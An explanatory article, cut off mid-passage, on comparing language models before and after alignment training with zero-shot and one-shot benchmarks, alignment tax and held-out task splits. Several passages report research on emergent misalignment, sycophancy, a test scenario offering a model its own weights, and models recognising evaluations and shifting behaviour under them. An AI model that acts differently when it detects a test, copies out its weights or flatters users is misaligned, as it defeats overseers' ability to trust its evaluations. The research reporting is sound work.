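# Measuring zero-shot and one-shot performance of aligned language models on classification and generation tasks

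## What is being compared: models before and after alignment, on tasks they have not seen

Zero-shot and one-shot evaluations measure what alignment training does to a language model. An evaluator tests the model before and after alignment training on tasks that the training did not cover, then compares the scores. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving a solved example, while a one-shot prompt adds one. The tasks range from choosing between "yes" and "no" to writing a summary. Researchers want to know whether the habits a model learns in alignment training carry over to new tasks, and whether the training damaged any of its existing abilities.

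### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss over a very large body of text. The loss at each position is −log p(next token | text so far), which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that followed. A base model has had pretraining but no alignment training.

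Nothing in that objective requires a model to answer a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling act and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Because both outputs contain the correct name, a scorer that checks only for the name passes both models, but one that compares the whole output with a reference answer may well fail the base model.

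Developers get from one kind of output to the other with a handful of training methods, usually several in sequence.

*Supervised instruction tuning* continues next-token prediction on instructions paired with good answers. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to respond, not to predict what users type. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each dataset, and trained a model called FLAN on them.

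In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people first compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the model's starting behavior. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT by instruction-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 and then applying RLHF. Their labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt.

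*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, measured against the probabilities the starting model gave them.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the human judgement with a check. The model receives a reward when its answer to a maths problem matches the known answer, or when its code passes the tests.

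The Tülu 3 recipe uses three of these stages in sequence, training on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then some ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Some newer recipes are broader. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, as Lambert describes it, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one. Comparing an aligned model with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of the whole process, unless the developer also released the intermediate models.

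"Aligned" here describes how a model was trained and doesn't guarantee that it behaves well. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. Rewards for correct algebra have even less to do with anyone's values, but they are part of the same training and affect the same benchmark scores.

### No example, one example, several

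Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, fixed the vocabulary when they introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Their settings differ in the number of solved examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt:

- Few-shot: several demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, which was as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens could hold.
- One-shot: a single demonstration, together with a description of the task in words.
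- Zero-shot: the description alone.

The weights stay fixed in all three. Whatever the model gets from a demonstration, it gets by reading it.

Brown and colleagues gave one-shot its own name because it resembles the way people explain tasks to each other. A crowd worker usually sees a description and one worked example before labelling data. They describe zero-shot, which gives no example, as the most convenient setting but also the hardest, at times "unfairly hard". For example, a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash doesn't specify the columns, so a human might get it wrong too.

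GPT-3's own scores show how much the setting matters, and that the effect is not always in the expected direction.

| Accuracy of GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

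On WebQuestions, the examples nearly triple the score. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. On LAMBADA, a single example lowers the score. The prompts with examples used a fill-in-the-blank layout that the zero-shot prompt did not, and the researchers guess that the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. One-shot scores therefore do not always fall between zero-shot and few-shot scores.

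"Zero-shot" refers only to the number of examples in the prompt, so a model can be tested zero-shot on entailment even if it saw thousands of entailment problems during instruction tuning. To make sure the tasks were also new to FLAN, Wei and colleagues kept whole families of related datasets out of its training.

Zero-shot performance matters most for an assistant, because people mostly just type what they want. In the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues gathered, largely from customers of OpenAI's API, a plain instruction was the most common way to specify a task, though a few customers' prompts relied on examples or an unfinished text instead. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2025) analysed 211,414 requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's chat models. Among long-term users, most first requests consisted of one or two bare requests. By the twentieth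 conversation, users supplied more context. This evidence is indirect, since Zhu and colleagues did not count solved examples, and any that users pasted in would presumably have been counted as context. WildChat's users may also be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found enough differences between them and the users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot to advise against generalising to the average person who chats with a model.

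A base model does worst zero-shot, for reasons that may have little to do with what it knows, and this complicates the comparison. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was much weaker zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering and entailment, and suggest that an instruction without examples looks too little like pretraining text. This is a good reason to test the models one-shot as well. If one example closes most of the gap between the base model and the aligned model, the base model probably had the ability but needed a cue to use it.

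### Choosing an answer and writing one

Wei and colleagues divide tasks by their output. Classification tasks, which include multiple choice, have a fixed set of possible answers, while generation tasks have free-text answers.

Entailment is a standard classification task: given one statement, does another follow from it? Here is an invented item as a zero-shot prompt.

```
Does the hypothesis follow from the premise? Answer yes or no.

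Premise: The museum closed its east wing in March and has not reopened it.
Hypothesis: Visitors can enter the east wing today.
Answer:
```

The one-shot version puts a solved item in front.

```
Does the hypothesis follow from the premise? Answer yes or no.

Premise: Ana sold her car to a neighbour last week.
Hypothesis: A neighbour of Ana's bought a car.
Answer: yes

Premise: The museum closed its east wing in March and has not reopened it.
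Hypothesis: Visitors can enter the east wing today.
Answer:
```

The right answer is "no". An evaluator can compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token and take the more probable one as its answer, without having the model generate any text. Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 on such tasks in essentially this way.

A summary is a generation task. Zero-shot:

```
Summarise the text in one sentence.

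Text: The ferry to the island will not run on Tuesday because the harbour authority is repairing the pier. Passengers with tickets for that day may travel on Wednesday or ask for a refund.
Summary:
```

And one-shot:

```
Summarise the text in one sentence.

Text: The town library will open on Sundays from May. The council found the money after 2,000 residents signed a petition.
Summary: The town library will open on Sundays from May, after 2,000 residents signed a petition.

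Text: The ferry to the island will not run on Tuesday because the harbour authority is repairing the pier. Passengers with tickets for that day may travel on Wednesday or ask for a refund.
Summary:
```

Many different summaries would be acceptable, such as "Pier repairs have cancelled Tuesday's ferry, and ticket holders can travel on Wednesday or get a refund." Because there is no list of permitted outputs whose probabilities an evaluator could compare, a person or program has to judge the text. The example in a one-shot prompt also serves a different purpose in each task. In the entailment prompt it mostly shows that one lower-case word is enough, whereas in the summary prompt it shows the length, the tone and how much detail to leave out.

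Classification is easier to score than generation, but people use it much less. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers sort the API prompts by purpose, and 45.6% were open-ended generation, 4.2% summarisation and 3.5% classification. If alignment lowers performance only on classification benchmarks, the loss may be real but affect little of what people do with the model.

The blocks above are what a base model would receive. An aligned model takes the same words inside a *chat template*, the fixed pattern of markers used to format conversations in its training data. The template gives each message a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. It puts a marker with the role's name before each message and a closing marker after it. The input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model generates the reply next. Markers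 differ between model families. A base model typically has no such template, only a few special tokens, such as those for the beginning and end of a text.

This leaves the evaluator with no neutral choice. Omitting the template gives the aligned model input in a format that its later training never used, while including it gives the base model symbols that are meaningless to it. Identical inputs therefore put one model at a disadvantage, and if each model is given its natural format instead, the inputs are no longer identical.

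### Does the behaviour spread, and does the ability survive?

InstructGPT shows why these questions need separate answers. Its fine-tuning data was over 96% English and contained very little code, yet the model could follow instructions to summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do these things, but it needed more careful prompting. The tendency to follow instructions had generalised to new tasks, but Ouyang and colleagues saw scores drop over the same training on several public benchmarks for reading comprehension and translation.

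A single benchmark score does not separate a change in ability from a change in behaviour. Zero-shot accuracy on entailment rises if the model gets better at entailment, but also if it merely starts to answer when asked. Scores on tests of behaviour can likewise rise with ability. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote around two hundred comparisons to test whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless, and larger models did somewhat better on them even without alignment. They suspected that the honesty items overlapped most with ability, since those items partly measured accuracy.

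Behaviour that the intervention never demonstrated gives cleaner evidence that its effects spread. Askell and colleagues steered their models with a prompt of fourteen example conversations. None showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful, yet the models' choices on the harmlessness items improved.

### The alignment tax, and what "before" means

The usual measure of lost ability is the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a plain difference, which in simplified notation is

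tax = Φ(before, D) − Φ(after, D)

where D is a set of general test tasks and Φ is the score on them. If the model falls from 70 to 67, the tax is 3 points. If it rises from 70 to 72, the tax is −2, and the usual name for that is an alignment bonus. Askell and colleagues used both words in 2021, for a case in which the intervention could be nothing more than their long prompt: it cost small models accuracy on Python problems and helped the largest ones.

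The formula is simple, but "before" has two common readings. Sun and colleagues write their definition with the pretrained model in that place. Their experiments, though, add safety training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, models that had already been through instruction tuning. What they measure is the cost of more alignment on top of some. Suppose a base model scores 60, its instruction-tuned version 66, and the version with added safety training 63. Against the instruction-tuned model the safety training carries a tax of 3 points. Against the base model the whole process earned a bonus of 3. Both statements are true, and they are consistent, because the stages add up:

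Φ(base) − Φ(final) = [Φ(base) − Φ(instruct)] + [Φ(instruct) − Φ(final)]

−3 = −6 + 3

A developer deciding whether to add a stage of safety training needs the second bracket. Someone asking how alignment as a whole has changed a model needs the left-hand side, which can't be measured in a study that starts with an instruction-tuned model.

The "before" model's prompt must also be chosen, and it can affect the comparison. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen few-shot prefix, with both models' weights unchanged. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details affected accuracy on LAMBADA much more than their alignment prompt did.

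## Choosing the benchmark suites

The size of the alignment tax depends on which test tasks the evaluator picks. In *INSTRUCTEVAL*, Chia, Hong and colleagues (2024) scored more than ten open instruction-tuned models on five problem-solving benchmarks and, where they could, measured the change from each base model. Mosaic-Chat, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, gained 13.6 points on CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, but lost 7.4 on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage. Its average gain of 3.3 points across the five benchmarks therefore depends on which ones were included.

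### Four families of benchmark

Most evaluators take their tasks from public suites, which fall roughly into four families. The table gives the number of questions that evaluators normally score and the number of solved examples that published results most often use. Both numbers vary a little between papers.

| Family | Suite | Task | Size | Answer | Usual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older language understanding | ANLI | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 3,200 | One of 3 options | 0 |
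| | RTE | The same, with easier items | 277 | One of 2 | 0 |
| | ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 1,172 | Usually one of 4 | 0 or 25 |
| | BoolQ | Questions about a passage | 3,270 | Yes or no | 0 |
| | WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 273 | One of 2 | 0 |
| | HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a scene | 10,042 | One of 4 | 0 or 10 |
| | LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 5,153 | One word | 0 |
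| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | One of 4 | 5 |
| | MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 12,032 | One of up to 10 | 5 |
| | GPQA | Graduate-level science | 448, or 198 in the "Diamond" subset | One of 4 | 0 or 5 |
| | BBH | 23 tasks, such as logical deduction | 6,511 | An option or a short text | 3 |
| | GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 1,319 | Worked solution ending in a number | 5 or 8 |
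| | MATH | Competition mathematics | 5,000 | Worked solution | 0 or 4 |
| Free-form | IFEval | Obey constraints, such as a minimum length | 541 | Text that a program checks | 0 |
| | AlpacaEval | Everyday instructions | 805 | Text that a model judge compares with another model's | 0 |
| | MT-Bench | Conversations of two turns | 80 | Text that a model judge grades | 0 |
| | Arena-Hard | Difficult requests from real users | 500 | Text that a model judge compares with another model's | 0 |
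| | HumanEval | Write a short Python function | 164 | Code that must pass tests | 0 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in real software, as an agent | 500 | Code that must pass tests | 0 |
| Aligned behaviour | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 817 | An option or free text | 0, nominally |
| | BBQ | Questions that invite a social stereotype | 58,492 | One of 3 | 0 |

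None of these suites is conventionally run with one example, so an evaluator who wants one-shot scores has to run both models and can't copy figures from their release notes. Zero-shot settings also need checking, because the standard TruthfulQA prompt opens with six solved trivia questions that remain when the evaluator sets the number of examples to zero.

The older collection comes from the evaluation of GPT-3, and many researchers now run it through the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source library that can run almost any benchmark on almost any model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), written by the library's maintainers, points out that most of these benchmarks predate prompting. Their designers expected researchers to fine-tune a model on a training set with a fixed list of labels. Others adapted the tests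 later, so there is often no official zero-shot version, and the adaptations differ. Mistral 7B, a base model, got 50.1% of ARC-Challenge right zero-shot with one common prompt style and 72.4% with another. Falcon-7B, also a base model, fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about chance, with the same change. "ARC-Challenge, zero-shot" therefore doesn't fully specify a measurement. The collection's advantage is that a base model can take most of it without following instructions, because the evaluator can read the answer from the model's probabilities.

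The knowledge and reasoning sets are harder, and several were created because models had become too good at earlier benchmarks. MMLU-Pro raises the number of options from four to as many as ten, which makes guessing less likely to succeed. BBH collects tasks that its authors believed were beyond the models of 2022. Published scores on these sets usually come from prompts with several examples, often including written-out reasoning, which zero-shot prompts omit.

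Free-form tests most closely match the goals of alignment training. They are also the hardest for a base model, which may continue the prompt instead of answering it.

The last family of benchmarks tests conduct. BBQ presents its questions in two conditions. In an invented example in its style, an older and a younger applicant took a typing test, and the question is who did badly. In the ambiguous condition, the model gets no further information, and the right answer is that one can't tell. In the disambiguated condition, another sentence names the person who did badly, which gives the right answer. A model that relies on the stereotype makes mistakes mostly in the ambiguous condition, while a model that has learned to avoid the topic makes them in the disambiguated condition.

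### Saturation, and why it matters less here than on a leaderboard

A benchmark is saturated when the models under test get nearly everything right. The best models of late 2026 have saturated the whole older collection, as well as MMLU, BBH, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. GPQA and MMLU-Pro stayed useful longer, but they and IFEval now do little to separate frontier models.

In a before-and-after comparison, a saturated test can hide gains and, less obviously, losses. If a model scores 97% before the training, its score can rise by at most 3 points, and part of that gap will be due to mistakes in the answer key. Training that weakens the model may make it fail only questions near the limit of its ability, and a saturated test has hardly any of those. The score then stays at 97%, and the training appears to have done no harm.

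Benchmarks can also be too hard. Chia and colleagues report that Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, gained 49.7 points on DROP over its base model and 0.0 points on HumanEval. Neither model solved any of the 164 HumanEval problems, so the 0.0 gain is not evidence that the training left coding ability unchanged.

So whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the pair of models being compared. Most published before-and-after comparisons use open models of modest size, because they need the earlier model's weights and frontier developers rarely release those. ARC-Challenge or GSM8K may be useless for ranking the best current systems but still leave plenty of room for improvement in a model with 4 billion parameters. A sensible check is to score the earlier model first and drop any suite on which it scores close to the ceiling or to chance.

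### What alignment papers run

Recent alignment research tends to pair a large set of behavioural tests with a small capability check. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight open instruction-tuned models on each of thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 items. They checked capability with ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval. They chose these because none needs a judge, and because IFEval covers open-ended instruction following, which a multiple-choice test would miss. If the three scores fell by more than 5 points on average while misalignment rose, they flagged the result as possibly confounded, because the model may be giving bad answers as a result of becoming less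 able.

Averaged over the thirteen datasets, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six models changed by at most 1.7 points. Ministral also had the largest rise in misalignment, so Domingues and colleagues say part of the rise may be lost ability. For comparisons across domains, they also excluded GSM8K when the fine-tuning data was mathematical and ARC when it was scientific.

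After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 1.0 point higher on the capability average, but its share of coherent answers to the behavioural prompts fell by 26.5 points, the largest drop of any model. An answer counted as coherent if a model judge scored it above 50 out of 100 for understanding the prompt and responding meaningfully. A model can still get an arithmetic problem right and ramble when someone wants advice. A reader who saw only the three benchmarks would conclude that fine-tuning had not harmed Qwen3-8B.

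O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, give a good picture of the behavioural side. They tried to stop a model from generalising bad habits in its training data while letting it keep harmless ones. For broad misalignment they used six tests:

- eight free-form prompts from the original work on emergent misalignment
- an open-ended version of a 4,174-question corpus on deception, power seeking and similar conduct
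- 300 sampled answers to the single question "What are your goals?"
- StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests
- 200 questions about the model's goals and motivations
- a customer-service scenario in which someone offers the model a chance to copy out its own weights

They also measured whether harmless habits from the same data survived, such as answering in German or in capitals. No standard suite contains this kind of retention test, and for their question it was more informative than a score on school science would have been.

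Two papers are too few to establish a norm, but the division of labour between them is easy to understand. Behaviour shows in free text, so researchers pay for judges to assess it and keep the capability check short and mechanical. The drawback is that the capability check samples tasks that people seldom bring to an assistant.

### What people use the models for

Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering together made up only about 18% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public benchmarks focus much more on classification and question answering because, according to Ouyang and colleagues, benchmark designers favour tasks that automatic metrics can score.

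They also tested whether the mismatch matters. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's collection of public tasks, and separately on a similar collection called T0, using about a million examples each time. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions were better than plain GPT-3, but only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix. Training on a broad range of public tasks reliably raises scores on other public tasks, but here it made little difference that these customers would notice. InstructGPT had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, though from different customers.

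The shares describe people who tried early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, before ChatGPT existed and before people gave models whole software projects, so they are too old to use as weights in a 2026 evaluation. But the direction they show has probably not reversed, and even then a suite made up entirely of multiple-choice questions would have been a poor proxy for how people used the models.

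Accuracy benchmarks can miss problems in classification too, such as poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that calibration error on MMLU was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Higher calibration error makes a model's stated or implied confidence less reliable, which an accuracy score does not measure.

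### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Ren and colleagues mainly asked whether benchmarks labeled "safety" measure anything apart from general capability, and their finding on calibration was secondary. If the benchmarks don't, a developer can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

The method has three steps. They start with a table of scores for many models on twelve capability benchmarks, among them MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, GSM8K and BBH, and rescale each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. Next they find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position along that line:

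capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

where B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the vector of weights. Among 26 chat models this single number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in all twelve benchmarks, and among 27 base models for 78.3%. Finally they compute, for each safety benchmark, the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores, which compares how the two rank the models. They turn every safety score round, where necessary, so that higher means safer.

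| Benchmark | Intended to test | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Resistance to items written to fool models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Agreement with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Material for research on supervising expert-level answers | 77.7% |
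| BBQ, disambiguated | Control condition for the bias test | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite a manipulative prompt | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench test capability about as much as MMLU does. Ren and colleagues count any correlation under 40% as low. With 26 models, a Spearman correlation below roughly that level is also indistinguishable from zero, so the jailbreak and ambiguous-BBQ figures are best read as showing no clear relation. However, more capable chat models were clearly more sycophantic.

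The two halves of BBQ make the most useful pair in the table because they share a format and subject matter, yet only the disambiguated half closely tracks capability. Ren and colleagues criticize developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting accuracy on that half as a safety result, when BBQ included it only for comparison. They also observe that tests of moral knowledge tend to track capability and tests of propensity tend not to, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

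How far does this count against using TruthfulQA before and after alignment? Less than it may seem. The correlations run across models that differ in size, data and training compute. A before-and-after comparison holds pretraining fixed, so the biggest source of variation in capability drops out. InstructGPT is a case in point. It gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, while its scores on several reading benchmarks fell during the same training. A general rise in ability is a poor explanation for that pattern. (Ouyang and colleagues had people rate free-text answers, whereas Ren and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, so the two results don't bear on exactly the same test.)

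Ren and colleagues expect the practice of holding the model constant to erode. They say image recognition researchers once used robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted back to measures that did not. An individual evaluator can deal with this by always reporting capability scores next to the TruthfulQA score. A TruthfulQA gain is weak evidence of greater honesty if the capability scores also rise, and stronger evidence if they don't.

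### Tests that the model recognises as tests

A behavioural benchmark is meant to predict how a model behaves outside the test. Its predictions are less reliable if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently during one. The problem is worse when comparing a model before and after alignment, because alignment training may change how well the model recognises tests.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify 500 chat transcripts as coming from evaluations or real use. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family, while ten times as many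 parameters added only about 0.07 and switching on a reasoning mode added nothing reliable.

Some of that gain may come from the familiar zero-shot effect, in which an instruction-tuned model is better at answering any question. Much of the detection also relied on test-like formatting. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on a second dataset, in which formatting and actual test purpose varied independently. This shallow detection is still a concern for anyone who runs benchmarks, because benchmarks do have test-like formatting.

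To test whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour, Nayan and colleagues added one sentence of framing to 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench suite. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% with the plain request. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt insisted that the situation was real. Because both framings lowered compliance, the experiment doesn't show that models behave well when graded and badly otherwise. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes them more careful. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B. The experiment does show that one sentence of framing can change a safety score by more than many alignment interventions do.

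Frontier models seem to go further in recognising tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the model acted on the possibility. Anthropic's own audit came closer to testing this, by using interpretability tools to look for internal signs of test awareness that connected to a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, as cheema (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so nobody knows how much to discount a good score.

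All of this concerns refusals and other conduct. None of these findings shows that a model does arithmetic differently when it recognises GSM8K.

### A small mix for a before-and-after comparison

No single suite covers ability, instruction following, open-ended writing and conduct. Running everything in the table would be mostly redundant because the capability benchmarks correlate strongly, and six parts are enough for most purposes.

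- *ARC-Challenge*, or MMLU-Pro if the "before" model already gets nine in ten right. A base model can take either without having learned to follow instructions, so a fall after alignment is more likely to be a real loss of knowledge or reasoning. Running it zero-shot and one-shot shows how much of any gap is format.
- *GSM8K*, or competition mathematics for a stronger model. A worked solution has many steps at which damage can show, and the final number is easy to check. If the alignment training rewarded correct mathematics, this is no longer a held-out task, and BBH is a better choice.
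- *IFEval*, because following instructions is what alignment training should improve, and a program can check the result. IFBench, a newer set with constraints chosen to be unfamiliar, is safer if the training data contained IFEval-style constraints.
- *A few hundred open-ended prompts*, from Arena-Hard or, better, from the people who will use the model. This is the only part that resembles the larger share of use. Someone should also read a sample of the answers for coherence, which the capability scores of Qwen3-8B failed to reflect.
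- *BBQ, both conditions*, with separate scores. A sample of a thousand or so items from each is plenty. The ambiguous half measures bias with little interference from general ability, and the disambiguated half exposes a model that has merely learned to answer "can't tell". TruthfulQA is a reasonable addition, so long as its score appears beside the capability scores.
- *Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones*, each in a plain version and in a version that presents the situation as real. The harmless requests catch a model that has started refusing everything. The two versions show how far the refusal rate depends on framing, and if that dependence differs before and after alignment, the change in the plain score alone would mislead.

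## Checking that the test tasks are unseen

If alignment training covered what a benchmark tests, a higher score on that benchmark does not show that the training generalises. The training data can overlap with the benchmark by including the same questions, similar questions from the same source, or only questions in the same format. Which kinds of overlap an evaluator must rule out depends on the claim the test is meant to support.

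| What is new in the test | Example | What a gain can show |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Train on GSM8K's training problems, test on its test problems | The model learned this kind of problem, not only particular answers |
| The dataset | Train on other entailment datasets, test on RTE | The skill survives a change of source and style |
| The task type | Train on everything except entailment, test on RTE | Following instructions carries over to another task |
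| The constraint or answer format | Train on "write at least 300 words", test on "end every sentence with an emoji" | The skill doesn't depend on the particular demands in the training data |

The change in the bottom row can occur alongside any of the others. A familiar task with an unfamiliar answer format can be harder for a model than a new task in a familiar format.

### Holding out whole task types

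Wei and colleagues ran the best-known early test of generalisation to new task types with FLAN. They sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type, and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included no dataset from any cluster it belonged to. Some earlier researchers had required only that the dataset itself be absent from training.

Wei and colleagues left out one cluster of tasks at a time. To test entailment, they instruction-tuned the base model on the other clusters. To test translation, they started again from the base model and tuned it on every cluster except translation. FLAN is therefore a set of models, one for each cluster under test. Some clusters were too similar for this to be enough. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is much like deciding whether one follows from the other, so they also left out the paraphrase cluster when they tested entailment,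 and the entailment cluster when they tested paraphrase.

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets, and beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10. The count of 20 uses whichever phrasing of the instruction scored best for each dataset on labelled development examples, which a strictly zero-shot user wouldn't have. FLAN was trained from LaMDA-PT, not GPT-3, so the comparison before and after training is with LaMDA-PT. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts because it handled plain instructions badly. FLAN improved on it for most datasets, but for only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Those tasks consist of finishing a sentence, which a base model already does without instructions.

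Instruction tuning lowered the average score on unseen task types for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly forty training tasks used up a small model's capacity. For larger models, performance on the held-out clusters kept rising as Wei and colleagues increased the number of training clusters from one to seven. Only the sentiment analysis cluster added almost no improvement.

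Two other projects of the same period also separated training tasks from test tasks by type. For its model T0, the BigScience research collaboration used one fixed split instead of FLAN's rotation. It withheld four task types completely (entailment, coreference, sentence completion and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses) and tested a single trained model on all four. This requires much less training than a rotation, but the result depends on those four types. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks with written instructions, has 76 task types, and its standard split holds out 12 of them, with 119 English test tasks. Several of the 12 are generation tasks, such as writing titles and correcting grammar, while all four of T0's are classification tasks.

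### Why that split is hard to apply now

These splits control what goes into instruction tuning but not what goes into pretraining. This mattered less when pretraining text was mostly ordinary web pages and books. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report that Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo have since been pretrained partly on instruction data, and that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering.

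*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of models with public training data, describes adding instructions and written-out reasoning to midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on about 100 billion selected tokens. In a trial with one data mix, this raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. The midtraining sources included the Flan collection, which grew out of FLAN's own training tasks. A researcher could therefore leave entailment out of Olmo 3's instruction tuning and still be testing a model that had already been trained on entailment problems phrased as instructions.

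Developers can also tailor pretraining to a benchmark without adding instructions. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark training examples and keeps the most similar. Models trained on these documents needed 2.1 times less compute to match models trained on a strong existing selection. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did a weaker form of this by choosing their pretraining mixtures partly by benchmark scores.

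If a base model has already been trained to follow instructions, it is a less reliable baseline for comparing performance before and after alignment. Alignment training then has less to add, so its measured gain shrinks. The same training might look far more effective on an older base model. FLAN's method is still a good way to think about the problem, and it works for someone who controls the whole of training, but someone who downloads a base model usually can't reproduce it.

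### Keeping a second suite out of sight

A benchmark can influence a model even if none of its questions appear in the training data. Developers run benchmarks repeatedly while they decide which data to include and when to stop training, and they keep the choices that score best. After enough rounds, their training choices fit those benchmarks.

To guard against this, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) split their evaluation in *Tülu 3* into a development suite, which they used to make decisions, and an unseen suite, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. The number after each benchmark is the number of solved examples in the prompt, and an asterisk means that the prompt calls for written-out reasoning.

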